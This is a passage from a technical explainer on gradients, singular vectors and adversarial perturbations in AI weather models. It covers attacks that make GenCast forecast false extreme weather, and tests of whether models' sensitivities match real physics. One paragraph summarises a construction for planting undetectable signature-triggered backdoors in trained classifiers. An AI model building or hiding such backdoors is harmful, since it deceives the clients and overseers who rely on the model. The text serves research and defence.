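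The explanations also tended to match the equations worst where the network's forecasts were most accurate. In those regions small errors hardly grow, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still forecast well. That result comes from a system with three variables, and according to the paper, nobody has tested whether the same mismatch appears in operational weather models.

The plain gradient is the relevant one of the three for finding weak points, because an attribution can give a score of zero to the input that would change the forecast most.

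### Gradients from generative forecasters

Some newer models generate a possible state of the atmosphere from random numbers. One kind, the *flow model*, moves these numbers toward a realistic state in many small steps, using a network to compute the direction of each step. Because every step runs the network, ordinary reverse mode would have to go back through a very long chain of calculations.

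Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models*, solve a set of adjoint equations instead. Let $X$ be the partly generated state, $u$ the direction from the network, $c$ the sea surface temperature and $q$ the objective. As $t$ runs from the finished state back to the noise,

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=u,\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=-a\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial X},\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=-a\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial c}.$$

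The calculation starts with $a$ equal to the sensitivity of $q$ to the finished state and $w$ equal to zero. As it works back toward the noise, $a$ becomes the sensitivity of $q$ to each earlier, noisier state, and $w$ accumulates the influence of the sea temperature. At the noise, $w$ is the sensitivity of $q$ to $c$. The program recomputes $X$ as it goes, so it doesn't need to store the whole chain.

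This gives the sensitivity for one set of random numbers. An analyst can check it by changing the sea temperature and generating the forecast again with the same random numbers. With different numbers, the comparison would mix the effect of the sea temperature with ordinary differences in the weather. Finding the sensitivity of the average outcome requires averaging over many sets of random numbers.

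Dobra and colleagues tried the method on cBottle, which generates global weather states for a given sea surface temperature, date and time of day. For sunlight reflected from a patch of the North Atlantic, the changes predicted from the gradient typically differed from cBottle's actual changes by 0.76 watts per square metre. They then computed how sensitive the Earth's overall radiation balance is to sea temperatures from 1971 to 2020, and used the result to predict year-to-year changes in cBottle's output to within about 0.07 watts per square metre. The calculation takes hours on a graphics processor, whereas the standard approach with a physics-based climate model can take weeks on a supercomputer.

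However, the sensitivities in the Pacific were 10 to 100 times larger than in earlier work with climate models. Dobra and colleagues suggest that cBottle may depend strongly on the date, which they left out of this map. Sea temperature and date vary together in the data, so we may learn little about either from a gradient that holds the other fixed. The gradients can therefore be consistent with cBottle's output and still be wrong about the climate.

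### How gradients fail

In a chaotic system, gradients grow exponentially with the length of the forecast. The largest Lyapunov exponent of Lorenz '63 is about 0.9 per time unit, so over 20 time units a typical sensitivity reaches about $e^{0.9 \times 20} = e^{18}$, or 66 million. By the linear formula, changing an input by one millionth would change a variable by 66, but the system's first variable stays within a range about 40 wide. The gradient is mathematically correct, but it gives accurate effects only for changes too small to measure or make. Averaging gradients over many starting states helps little, because a few enormous values dominate the average.

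An analyst can spot this by plotting the size of the gradient against forecast length and looking for steady exponential growth. If it appears, a second run with a realistically sized push will show a much smaller effect than the gradient predicts. The usual remedies are to shorten the forecast or to measure the effect of realistic pushes over many runs.

*Saturation* is the opposite problem. Suppose a model predicts rainfall as $\max(0, x - 1)$, where $x$ is some measure of humidity. At $x = 0$ the gradient is zero, so humidity seems irrelevant, but raising $x$ to 3 would produce 2 units of rain. Large areas of zero or nearly zero sensitivity are therefore a reason to test larger changes in the inputs. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a straight line between two states. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 3$ the average is 2/3, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives the correct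 increase of 2. In a weather model, however, the line may pass through states that could never occur.

Comparing a gradient with finite differences catches both problems, as well as programming mistakes. The analyst chooses a perturbation, divides the actual change in the model's output by the change the gradient predicts, and repeats this with smaller and smaller perturbations. The ratio should approach 1, then scatter once the perturbations are so small that rounding errors dominate. For $J = x^2$ at $x = 1$, the ratio is 1.05 for a step of 0.1 and 1.005 for a step of 0.01. A ratio that settles at another value usually means the adjoint contains a mistake or omits a process.

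A small mismatch between computed derivatives and finite differences may be harmless. Sapienza, Bolibar and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations*, distinguish methods that differentiate the original equations and then approximate the result from methods that differentiate the finished program. Only the second kind should match the program's finite differences down to rounding error. The adjoint equations for flow models are of the first kind, so even a correct implementation will match only approximately.

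If the ratio never settles, the starting point may lie on a kink, where the slope on one side differs from the slope on the other. In Perkan and colleagues' study of Hurricane Ian, kinks came from both the network's activation function, which bends sharply at zero, and the absolute error used as the objective. They suggest smooth replacements for both, such as squared error, whose slope changes gradually as the error passes through zero.

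## Searching for the smallest change that alters the forecast

A gradient gives the effect of tiny changes to a forecast's inputs. Someone worried about a storm or a blackout usually wants to know something else: which change of realistic size would do the most damage. For a forecast objective $J$ and a starting state $s$, the problem is to

$$\text{maximise } |J(s+p)-J(s)| \quad \text{subject to } \|p\|\le\delta \text{ and } p \in C.$$

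Here $\|p\|$ is the overall size of the perturbation $p$, $\delta$ is the size limit, and $C$ is the set of changes that someone could physically make. Researchers can also fix the outcome and look for the smallest change that produces it, as Hoffman and colleagues did with Hurricane Iniki.

The set $C$ can matter more than the size limit. In the two-variable example, a change of size 1 can raise $x_1$ six steps ahead by 13.5 if $x_2$ can be changed, but by only 0.53 if it can't. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* changes only temperature and wind in its rainfall experiments, because moisture removed over an ocean would soon return from the sea. It applies the change 12 hours into the forecast, since nobody could act the moment a forecast came out.

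### Singular vectors

Forecasters often care about how much the whole forecast changes, not just one objective. A small perturbation $p$ turns into $Ap$, where $A$ is the Jacobian, so its *gain* is $\|Ap\|/\|p\|$. Diaconescu and Laprise (2012) define *singular vectors* as the mutually perpendicular perturbations that grow fastest over a chosen time, according to linear theory and a chosen measure of size. The first has the largest gain, the second has the largest gain among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.

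In the two-variable example, a perturbation $(p_1, p_2)$ becomes $(0.9p_1 + 5p_2,\ 0.8p_2)$ after one step. If it starts with length 1, the square of its gain is

$$(0.9p_1+5p_2)^2+(0.8p_2)^2 = 0.81\,p_1^2+9\,p_1p_2+25.64\,p_2^2.$$

The maximum of this is the larger eigenvalue of $A^{\mathsf T}A$, which is 26.43. Its square root, 5.14, is the largest one-step gain. The perturbation that grows this much points along about $(0.17, 0.98)$, so it is mostly a change to $x_2$ with a little $x_1$ added. In the perpendicular direction, $(0.98, -0.17)$, the two contributions to $x_1$ almost cancel, and the perturbation shrinks to 0.14 of its size.

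A weather model's Jacobian is too big to write down, but alternating forward and backward passes can find its singular vectors. Applied to $(1, 0)$, the tangent-linear model gives $(0.9, 0)$, and the adjoint maps this back to $(0.81, 4.5)$. After this one round, rescaling to length 1 gives $(0.18, 0.98)$, which is close to the leading singular vector. Weather centres use a more efficient version of this procedure, the Lanczos algorithm, which also finds the second and later singular vectors.

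Like sensitivities, singular vectors depend on the units. If we measure $x_2$ in hundredths, the largest one-step gain drops to 0.91, so every perturbation shrinks in one step, and the first singular vector points mainly along $x_1$. Meteorologists commonly measure perturbations by their energy, which puts wind and temperature on one scale.

### How weather centres came to use them

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began operational forecasting in 1979 without estimates of uncertainty. In the mid-1980s its researchers tried running a set of forecasts, called an *ensemble*, from the estimated states of the atmosphere at successive six-hour intervals. These forecasts stayed too close together, according to ECMWF's *Representing uncertainty in initial conditions* (2022), so a team under the physicist Tim Palmer turned to singular vectors. The linear models and adjoints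 they needed were then being developed for fitting forecasts to observations.

The centre could run only a few forecasts, so it made sense to start them from errors that would grow. *The ECMWF initial ensemble perturbation strategy* reports that singular vectors were first computed from a full set of atmospheric equations in 1991, at a very coarse resolution with 19 vertical levels. Molteni, who helped develop the method, dates the first operational ensemble to December 1992.

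Singular vectors don't show which errors the starting data are likely to contain, so ECMWF later added perturbations from an ensemble of data assimilations, which repeats the estimate of the current weather with slightly different inputs. ECMWF's *Ensemble of Data Assimilations (EDA)* explains that these perturbations cover the globe more evenly and have larger amplitudes in the tropics, but do not grow enough during the forecast. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* of June 2026 still lists a component based on singular vectors.

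Breeding is an alternative that takes less computation and needs no adjoint. The forecaster adds an arbitrary small perturbation, lets it evolve in the full model, shrinks it back to its original size and repeats. *An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability* (2014) points out that this finds the perturbations that have just grown fastest, which need not be the ones that will grow fastest next. In the two-variable example, repeated steps and rescaling turn almost any perturbation toward $(1, 0)$, a direction in which perturbations shrink by a tenth per step, so breeding would miss the push to $x_2$.

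Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, also use only forward runs, but they record every direction they try. In the two-variable example, suppose the first perturbation is $(0, 1)$. One step turns it into $(5, 0.8)$. Removing the part that points along $(0, 1)$ leaves $(5, 0)$, which becomes $(1, 0)$ after rescaling. Running the model from there gives $(0.9, 0)$. The two runs determine the whole Jacobian, so its singular vectors can be calculated in the ordinary way. In a larger system, the method stops after relatively few runs and computes the singular vectors of the small part of the Jacobian it has explored.

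Winkler and Denhard applied this to the one-day version of Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei with 13 million input numbers. They used 96 perturbed forecasts for each search and repeated it daily from December 2024 to February 2025. On average, random noise shrank considerably on the first day and took about four days to return to its original size, while the singular vectors grew from the start. Several singular vectors grew at similar rates, perhaps because 96 perturbations cover so few of the 13 million possible directions. The search may therefore have missed faster-growing ones.

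Similarly, in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025), the effect of random noise in the starting state eventually fades for most variables.

### Changes too large for linear theory

Singular vectors give the worst perturbation only while effects stay proportional to size. Suppose the objective is $J = a + b^2$ and both inputs are zero. The gradient is $(1, 0)$, so the linear approximation depends only on $a$. For a perturbation of size 0.1, changing only $a$ does raise $J$ the most. With a size limit of 3, changing only $a$ raises $J$ by 3, but the change $(0.5, 2.96)$ raises it by 9.25, so the worst perturbation now points in a different direction.

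A *conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation* is the perturbation that has the largest effect in the full model, without linear approximation, among those within a given size limit. According to *An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability*, the idea entered climate science through a study of a very simple model of the atmosphere and ocean. One early application used a model with two equations, and a later one used a model with 4,800 variables.

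The usual way to look for such a perturbation is *projected gradient search*. It repeatedly computes the gradient at the current perturbation, takes a step in that direction, and, if the step breaks a limit, moves to the nearest permitted perturbation. In the example with $a$ and $b$, a search that starts at $(0, 0.1)$ and moves by the full gradient each time reaches $(1, 0.3)$, then $(2, 0.9)$. The third step would go to $(3, 2.7)$, which has length 4.04, so the search shrinks it to $(2.23, 2.01)$. After seven steps it reaches $(0.55, 2.95)$, where $J$ is within 0.01 of its maximum. But a search that starts at exactly $(0, 0)$ never changes $b$, because the gradient along $b$ is zero there, and it ends at $(3, 0)$ with a third of the possible effect.

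Pu and colleagues therefore started their search for the worst initial errors in FuXi's cyclone forecasts with random perturbations, and ran it for 200 rounds per storm. Most earlier searches covered less than two days because longer ones took too much computation with physics-based models, but FuXi was fast enough for five-day searches. A storm's track is hard to differentiate, so they maximized the energy of the difference between the forecasts with and without the perturbation, in a box around the storm. They also filtered out of the gradient any features smaller than about 200 kilometres, because a model with a 25-kilometre grid does not represent them reliably.

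For Typhoon Chanthu in 2021, a perturbation about as large as ordinary errors in the starting data moved the storm's forecast position more than 1,400 kilometres by the fifth day. This happened in both FuXi and the physics-based model that Pu and colleagues used as a check. The most effective perturbation depended on the size limit, as in the toy example. With a quarter of that limit, the changes stayed within about 600 kilometres of the storm and moved its forecast position less than 400 kilometres. With twice the limit, the changes extended to the mid-latitude winds over western China.

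The pattern also depended on the length of the forecast, so a storm has no single set of sensitive points. A perturbation designed for a one-day forecast was near the storm's centre, and its influence faded after two days. The one designed for five days acted on several distant weather systems that later steered the storm.

Random perturbations of the same size had less effect, and so did mixtures of the worst perturbation and random noise. This is evidence that the search found an unusually effective pattern, but it doesn't rule out a better one. *A Synergistic Approach* (2026) looks for several such patterns, each the most effective one perpendicular to those before it, and uses them to start an ensemble of cyclone forecasts.

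### Attacks on the forecast

An attacker can use the same search to mislead people who rely on a forecast. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* studied this with GenCast, a Google model that produces ensembles of possible forecasts. The paper assumed that the attacker knows the model's code and parameters, which Google has published, and can slightly alter the gridded estimate of the current weather. The alteration is smaller than the influence of one of the roughly 100 satellites that contribute to the estimate.

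The experimenters randomly picked 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, along with random dates in 2022. For each place, they tried to make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain two days ahead. "Extreme" meant a departure from normal beyond the 99th percentile of yearly maximums. On average, they succeeded for all three.

They summarise the necessary change as less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements. In the experiments, this figure refers to an increase in noise, not the number of altered readings, and the changes can extend over the whole globe. On average, an increase of about 0.08 per cent was enough to produce false forecasts of extreme wind and temperature, and less than 0.05 per cent was enough for extreme rain. At the highest level tested, 0.25 per cent, the attack added an average of 24.6 °C to the forecast temperature and 221 millimetres to the forecast 12-hour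 rainfall.

A statistical test for excess noise would have detected 3.07 per cent of the wind attacks, 2.96 per cent of the temperature attacks and 0.20 per cent of the rain attacks. This assumes that the defender knows the normal amount of noise exactly, which no real weather centre does. Two older attack methods needed so much noise that the same test would have detected them more than 95 per cent of the time in five of six cases. But the test measures only the total amount of noise, so a detector that looks for suspicious patterns might do better.

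The attack alters only the forecast, so the harm would come from people failing to prepare for a real storm or evacuating a city for an imaginary one. In one experiment, the attack made GenCast predict that Cyclone Amphan would lose its rain over the ocean in May 2020. The real cyclone caused widespread flooding in Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka.

A real attacker would also face practical obstacles. The experiments altered the gridded data directly, but an attacker would have to alter observations before the weather centre combined them with other data. Weather centres issue new forecasts all the time, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception until someone acted on it. Checking alarming forecasts against a physics-based model would help against invented storms, but an attack that hid a real storm would leave no alarming forecast to check.

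*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* repeated the attack on 219 extreme rainfall events from 2022, this time to suppress the rain. The attack removed 95 per cent of the forecast rain in the target areas, but in a physically odd way. Its largest changes were high in the atmosphere, although this kind of rain forms mainly lower down, and in some cases the rain vanished without any increase nearby. The same perturbations reduced rainfall in GraphCast in examples from India and Brazil, but did not reduce it enough in one from Japan.

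Their own method steers GenCast while it generates the weather state, which tends to keep the result closer to states that are plausible under the model. Depending on its strength, the method removed between 31 and 85 per cent of the rain and shifted some of it to neighbouring areas. It also transferred better to GraphCast, although only partly in the Japanese case. They did not test either kind of perturbation in a physics-based model. The comparison suggests that an unrestricted search tends to find the model's own peculiarities.

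Arif and colleagues attacked a different model, FourCastNet, and tried to make its one-day forecast resemble the weather expected five days ahead. Changing only the temperature near the ground moved the forecast toward that target. An attack confined to part of South America changed the regional forecast but did not fully reach the target, possibly because the model mixes information from neighbouring areas.

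Arif and colleagues stress that these perturbations were smaller than random noise that barely affects FourCastNet. The temperature perturbation had 57 per cent of the noise's overall size, and the regional one had 11 per cent. But the noise was spread over 20 variables, while the attack changed only one. Among the values the attack changed, the typical change was about two and a half times as large as the noise for the temperature perturbation and twice as large for the regional one. The attack was more effective than noise for its total size, but not necessarily harder to notice where it occurred.

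### When a perfect forecaster cannot find the change

Although the searches have succeeded so far, even a forecaster that never makes a mistake cannot always find a system's weak points.

A *cryptographic hash* is a function that turns any file into a number of fixed length, such as 256 binary digits. Computing the number takes a tiny fraction of a second. For a good hash, no known method of finding a file that produces a given number is much faster than guessing. With 256 digits, guessing takes around $10^{77}$ tries, or more than $10^{51}$ years at a billion billion tries per second.

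Suppose a program that controls a pump shuts it down when it receives a long random password, and stores only the password's hash. Anyone with a copy of the program can predict exactly how the pump will respond to any given input. But nobody can find the input that stops it, even though the program determines what that input is, because finding it means reversing the hash. Almost every wrong password does nothing, so the pump's response doesn't show which guesses are closer. No one has proved that such hashes are hard to reverse, but people believe they are because many years of attempts have failed.

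A system can also be hard to search simply because it has many parts. For example, a perfect simulator of a power grid with 1,000 lines might take a millisecond to predict what happens when a given set of lines fails.

| Lines that fail together | Combinations | Time to simulate all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 second |
| 2 | 499,500 | 8 minutes |
| 3 | about 166 million | 46 hours |
| 4 | about 41 billion | 16 months |
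| 5 | about 8.3 trillion | 260 years |

Testing the lines one at a time may give no warning. If three parallel lines supply a town and any one can carry the full load, the town loses power only if all three fail. A search that picks the most damaging line first, then the best second line to add to it, would have no basis for choosing any of these three if it measured only blackouts, because losing one or two of them causes none.

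Neural networks can be hard to search too. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks built from units that compute $\max(0, x)$. They proved that it is *NP-complete* to determine whether any input in a given region produces a given kind of output, such as a temperature above 40 °C. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network, but a method that quickly found such an input whenever one exists, for every network, would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

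The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, then $\max(0, a+b-1)$ is 1 only when both are true, and $1-\max(0, 1-a-b)$ is 1 when at least one is. Combining such units, with a few more to keep the inputs at 0 or 1, gives a network that outputs 1 only when its input solves the puzzle, so finding such an input means solving the puzzle. This is easy once we know which units are on, because the network is then linear, but 300 units can be on or off in about $10^{90}$ combinations.

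Whoever trains a model can even hide a weakness in it on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a company that trains a classifier for a client and secretly adds a backdoor. Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. The company can choose the result for any input by changing the input slightly so that it contains one. If the signatures are secure, someone who can only run the classifier has no practical way to find an input on which it differs from one without the backdoor.

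A client who could read the code might notice that it checks signatures, but still could not forge one. A second construction hides the backdoor even from a client who sees all the parameters and the training data. It works only for certain simple training methods that use random numbers, and it relies on a further cryptographic assumption. In both cases, the classifier can perform well on every test the client runs, even though some small change to nearly any input would flip the answer.

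### Why searches usually succeed anyway

These results concern the hardest possible cases or systems designed to resist a search, and the atmosphere was not designed to resist one. Hoffman and colleagues needed ten rounds to move their simulated hurricane, and the attack on GenCast used 50. In a weather model, many small influences add up fairly smoothly, so the gradient can guide the search from almost any starting point, whereas a search of the pump program has nothing to guide it until it finds the right password.

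A search can also be useful to an attacker without finding the worst change. On the Iniki grid, the worst small perturbation has about 480 times the effect of a typical random one, so a search that achieves a tenth of that effect still does about 48 times better than a typical random perturbation. Proofs of hardness usually concern finding the exact answer or guaranteeing that a method works for every system, but an attacker doesn't need either.

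A better choice of objective often makes even the hard examples easier. When one of the grid's three parallel lines fails, nobody loses electricity, but the other two carry more power. An engineer who tracks the load on each line, instead of the number of customers without power, would see that the town depends on all three. The engineer can then check combinations from a shortlist of heavily loaded lines instead of most of the 166 million triples, but may miss a dangerous combination that includes lines not on the shortlist. Despite their proof, Katz and colleagues also settled most of the questions they asked about a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each.

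This is less reassuring for defenders than for attackers. One harmful perturbation shows that a model has a weak point, and running the model once confirms it. When a search finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the search may have started in the wrong place, like the one from $(0, 0)$ that never tried changing $b$. An approximate search can't rule this out, because that requires showing that no permitted change causes harm.

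## Testing a model's sensitivities against the real system

A search for damaging perturbations runs on the model, so its results apply to the real system only if the model's sensitivities are roughly right. *Sensitivity fidelity* is how closely a model's sensitivities match those of the system it forecasts.

A model's gradient can match the model's own finite differences and still be wrong about the real system. Suppose a model of the two-variable example has learned a coefficient of 3 instead of 5. Its gradient gives an effect of 3 on the next $x_1$ for a unit push to $x_2$, and running the model with and without the push also gives 3, but the real effect is 5. Testing the gradient against the real system therefore requires evidence from outside the model. From strongest to weakest, that evidence can come from an adjoint of the real system's equations, runs of a trusted simulation, a second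 independent model, or known physical mechanisms.

### Comparing with a known adjoint

The strongest test is possible when researchers know the system's equations exactly. Chen and colleagues studied Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which a fluid heated from below and cooled from above turns over in rising and sinking plumes. They simulated it in two dimensions on a grid of 128 by 64 points, treated the simulation as the real system, and computed its true sensitivities with an adjoint of the same simulation. The adjoint is *matched*, meaning it has the same variables, grid and starting states as the networks under test, so any disagreement comes from the networks.

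The data came from 70 simulations, each starting from rest with a different small disturbance in temperature. Four networks were trained on 50 of them to predict the flow one short step ahead, and the other 20 were used for testing. FNO and AFNO break the flow into waves of different lengths, while Swin Transformer and IFactFormer-RB use attention, which lets the network weigh information from different places. All four had the same training data, optimiser and loss, and the loss measured only forecast error.

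All four networks forecast well. Over 100 steps, with each forecast fed back in as the next input, their average error stayed below about 12 per cent of the size of the real fields, and below 6 per cent for the best network, IFactFormer-RB.

Chen and colleagues then chose a forecast objective, the average temperature in a small target region 20 steps ahead. According to the adjoint, this depended mainly on a long band of fluid outside the region, along the edge of a plume that later moved into it. They compared each network's sensitivities $\hat g$ with the true ones $g$ in two ways:

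$$\text{cosine similarity}=\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\|\hat g\|\,\|g\|},\qquad \text{relative error}=\frac{\|\hat g-g\|}{\|g\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two patterns match and 0 if they are unrelated, whatever their overall size. Relative error also counts differences in size. In the two-variable example, the true sensitivities of $x_1$ two steps ahead are $(0.81, 8.5)$. A model that doubles both has a cosine similarity of 1 but a relative error of 100%. A model that swaps them has a cosine similarity of 0.19.

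| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Cosine similarity | Relative error of sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | about 2 |

Three of the four networks had relative errors above 1, so their sensitivities were less accurate than if they had been zero everywhere. Swin Transformer made the second-best forecasts, but its sensitivities were no more accurate than those of the network with the worst forecasts. It broke the continuous band into patches of opposite sign and exaggerated the sensitivities near the target. The differences between the networks were similar for other target regions and longer forecasts.

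Checking the accuracy of another forecast quantity would not have reliably exposed the problem either. Chen and colleagues also evaluated the Nusselt number, which measures how much heat the flow carries upward. Swin Transformer's errors eventually exceeded AFNO's, but all four networks' errors were fairly small.

The cosine similarity also measures how useful a model is for finding weak points. It is the fraction of the largest possible effect that a small push achieves when it follows the model's gradient, compared with other pushes of the same size. A similarity of 0.3 therefore means roughly 30 per cent of the largest effect, whereas a random push on this grid would typically achieve about 1 per cent. These figures are approximate because Chen and colleagues averaged the similarity over time and over temperature and velocity. Even a model with poor sensitivity fidelity can thus help an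 attacker do much better than chance. It would be less useful to a defender deciding what to protect, because the map shows little sensitivity along much of the band that matters.

It is unclear why the networks differ so much. Chen and colleagues suspect that the networks' designs are responsible. For example, networks that work with waves may lose narrow local features. But the networks may also differ in how many parameters they have, how training went and how smooth they are, and nobody has run the controlled experiments that would separate these causes.

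### Training on sensitivities as well as forecasts

Good forecasts leave room for wrong sensitivities because ordinary training never compares the slopes directly. Park and colleagues added this comparison for the Lorenz '63 system. If $F$ is the real forecast map, $A$ its Jacobian, and $\hat F$ and $\hat A$ the network's versions, their loss at each training point $x$ was

$$\|\hat F(x)-F(x)\|^2+\lambda\,\|\hat A(x)-A(x)\|^2,$$

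where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. This is called *Jacobian matching*.

This nearly eliminated the errors in the networks' Lyapunov exponents. For a plain network, the combined error fell from 9.7 to 0.01. If the error of 9.7 were all in the negative exponent, the network's estimate of how much of a push remains would be off by a factor of 2.6 after 0.1 time units and by a factor of nearly 130 after 0.5.

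Jacobian matching also reduced the error in the plain network's long-run average state from 15.2 to 0.65. But a network with a design common in image recognition had an error of only 0.78 when trained on forecasts alone, although its exponents were badly wrong. So even an accurate long-run average is weak evidence that a model has the right sensitivities.

The exponents are average growth rates under the Jacobians along the system's path, so they depend on the slopes. Training on forecasts determines these slopes only indirectly, through the differences between neighbouring training points. The states of Lorenz '63 lie close to a thin sheet, so almost no training points are neighbours across it, and the data barely constrain the slope in that direction. The Jacobian gives the slope in every direction at every training point. In the two-variable example, a single Jacobian would give the coefficient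 5 even if $x_2$ were zero in every record.

Park and colleagues explain the effect on long-run behaviour with a theorem about *shadowing*. One path shadows another if it starts nearby and stays close to it forever. For an idealised class of chaotic systems, the theorem guarantees that every real path has a model path that shadows it, if the model is close to the real system in both its values and its slopes. Without the condition on slopes, the theorem doesn't apply, and the networks trained only on forecasts followed paths that the real system almost never takes.

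Jacobian matching requires the true Jacobian, which for Lorenz '63 is a table of nine numbers calculated from the equations. Nobody has such a table for the atmosphere. A weather model could learn from the sensitivities of a physics-based model, but it would reproduce that model's errors. Chen and colleagues leave open whether training on sensitivities would help large forecasting models without making their forecasts worse.

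### Adjoints for real weather

Researchers have also compared AI models with the adjoints of physics-based weather models. In one such comparison, described in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Tian, Holdaway and Kleist tested GraphCast and NeuralGCM against the physics-based model MPAS. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that combines conventional equations for the movement of air with learned components.

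Weather moves with the wind, so a forecast for one place should depend largely on the air upwind of it. GraphCast lacked this upwind pattern and remained sensitive to conditions at the forecast location itself. It also overestimated sensitivities to moisture by about a factor of ten, so someone planning to weaken a storm by removing water vapour could expect about ten times the real effect. NeuralGCM's sensitivities varied erratically from one height to the next.

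Other evidence is more favourable. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025), from CW3E, a weather research centre in San Diego, presents a sensitivity study of Xynthia, a cyclone that hit western Europe in 2010. In *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026) cite that study both for sensitivities that agree well with those from a physics-based adjoint and for false sensitivities near the top of the model.

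None of these comparisons uses matched adjoints. Chen and colleagues point out that an AI model and a physics-based model can disagree because they use different variables, grids or starting data, even if neither has bad gradients. A tenfold error is hard to explain that way, but smaller disagreements may not be due to errors in the AI model.

The reference gradients can also be inexact. *WRF-JAX v1.1.28* (2026) presents a regional physics-based weather model that supports automatic differentiation. The model's radiation code looks up values in tables, which have no slope between entries, so it uses an approximate one. This is one reason the model's gradients don't fully agree with its own finite differences.

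### Trying perturbations in a trusted simulation

Researchers without an adjoint can run a physics-based simulation with and without a perturbation, then compare the difference between the two runs with the difference the AI model predicts. This also works for perturbations too large for gradients to approximate well.

In their convection benchmark, Chen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the simulation and the four networks. Each network responded almost exactly as its gradient predicted, but not as the simulation did. The adjoint predicted the simulation's responses well except for the largest perturbations, so the networks' errors came mainly from wrong sensitivities rather than from the size of the perturbations.

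Testing only the perturbations that a model identifies as important can expose false alarms but not omissions. Suppose a model of the two-variable example forecasts $x_1$ but ignores $x_2$. Its sensitivities two steps ahead are $(0.81, 0)$, so the test would perturb only $x_1$. The real system would show the predicted effect of 0.81, and the model would pass despite missing the effect of 8.5 from $x_2$. Pu and colleagues' check of FuXi's cyclone perturbations in a physics-based model was largely a test of this kind. It confirmed that the perturbations grow, but could not show whether FuXi had missed worse ones.

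Random perturbations can reveal omissions in a model's sensitivities. If the perturbations are small and spread evenly over all inputs, the typical error in the predicted effect, divided by the typical true effect, equals the relative error of the sensitivities. A hundred perturbations are enough to estimate this ratio to within about 10 per cent. *WRF-JAX* similarly perturbs all its fields at random to check its approximate gradients against its own finite differences.

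In *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models*, Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues (2024) tested three weather models with a realistic perturbation, the correction that a weather centre would make after a single pressure reading in the North Pacific. In the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's physics-based model, a gravity wave spread out from the spot within six hours. Gravity waves are ripples that form when displaced air sinks or rises back toward its original level. Of the two AI models, SFNO produced only a weak wave and GraphCast produced none. Apart from the wave, the horizontal pattern was similar in all three models, but the effect was much stronger and reached much higher into the atmosphere in the AI models.

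### Moving a perturbation to a second model

If two very different models respond to a perturbation in the same way, the response is less likely to be a quirk of either. Vonich and Hakim (2026) ran this test on GraphCast in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They took 732 forecasts from 2020, two for each day, and used GraphCast's gradients to adjust each starting state so that the forecast matched the next 14 days of weather as closely as possible. They began with a two-day forecast and extended it three days at a time, because gradients become harder to follow in longer forecasts. The method requires knowing the outcome in advance, so it can't yet improve real forecasts.

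The 86 per cent reduction in ten-day error mentioned earlier is an average for squared error, and corresponds to a fall of about 63 per cent in the typical error. The smallest reduction in squared error across the 732 cases was 77 per cent. Vonich and Hakim then started Pangu-Weather from the same adjusted states. Its squared error fell most on day four, by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast on the same day, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse.

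Part of this gap comes from technical differences between the models. GraphCast starts from two states six hours apart, while Pangu-Weather accepts only one, so Pangu-Weather could not use half of the adjustments. It also has no inputs for vertical wind or rain, and the states had to be converted to its finer grid. But Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's own errors. In their earlier test on a single heatwave in 2021, Pangu-Weather had improved about as much as GraphCast, which suggested that GraphCast's errors played little part, but the larger sample did not support that explanation.

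They also considered whether their adjustments were just adversarial perturbations. Their better argument against this is that each adjusted starting state had to fit 56 successive weather states, which would be difficult for a perturbation that exploits one flaw in the network. They also argue that they reduced an error, while an attacker tries to increase one. This is not convincing, since Arif and colleagues' attack on FourCastNet also reduced a distance, the one between the forecast and the attacker's target.

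The average adjustment was also physically plausible. It strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather-balloon measurements suggest that the starting data underestimate part of this circulation. But adding only the average adjustment to the starting states reduced the error by 1 to 2 per cent, so most of the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date.

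Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tried to separate real corrections to the starting data from changes that compensated for GraphCast's errors. They let the procedure change some of GraphCast's parameters as well as the starting state. For 36 dates in 2017, changing only the parameters reduced the squared error over ten days by 76 per cent, and changing only the starting state reduced it by 79 per cent, so the size of the improvement did not help distinguish real corrections from compensation.

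They then used Pangu-Weather as a check on GraphCast. They kept a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. If a change helped only GraphCast, they adjusted GraphCast's parameters instead. The table shows how much, on average, the changes to the starting state alone reduced the typical error in a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns over ten days.

| | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
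|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| With the referee | 31% | 21% |

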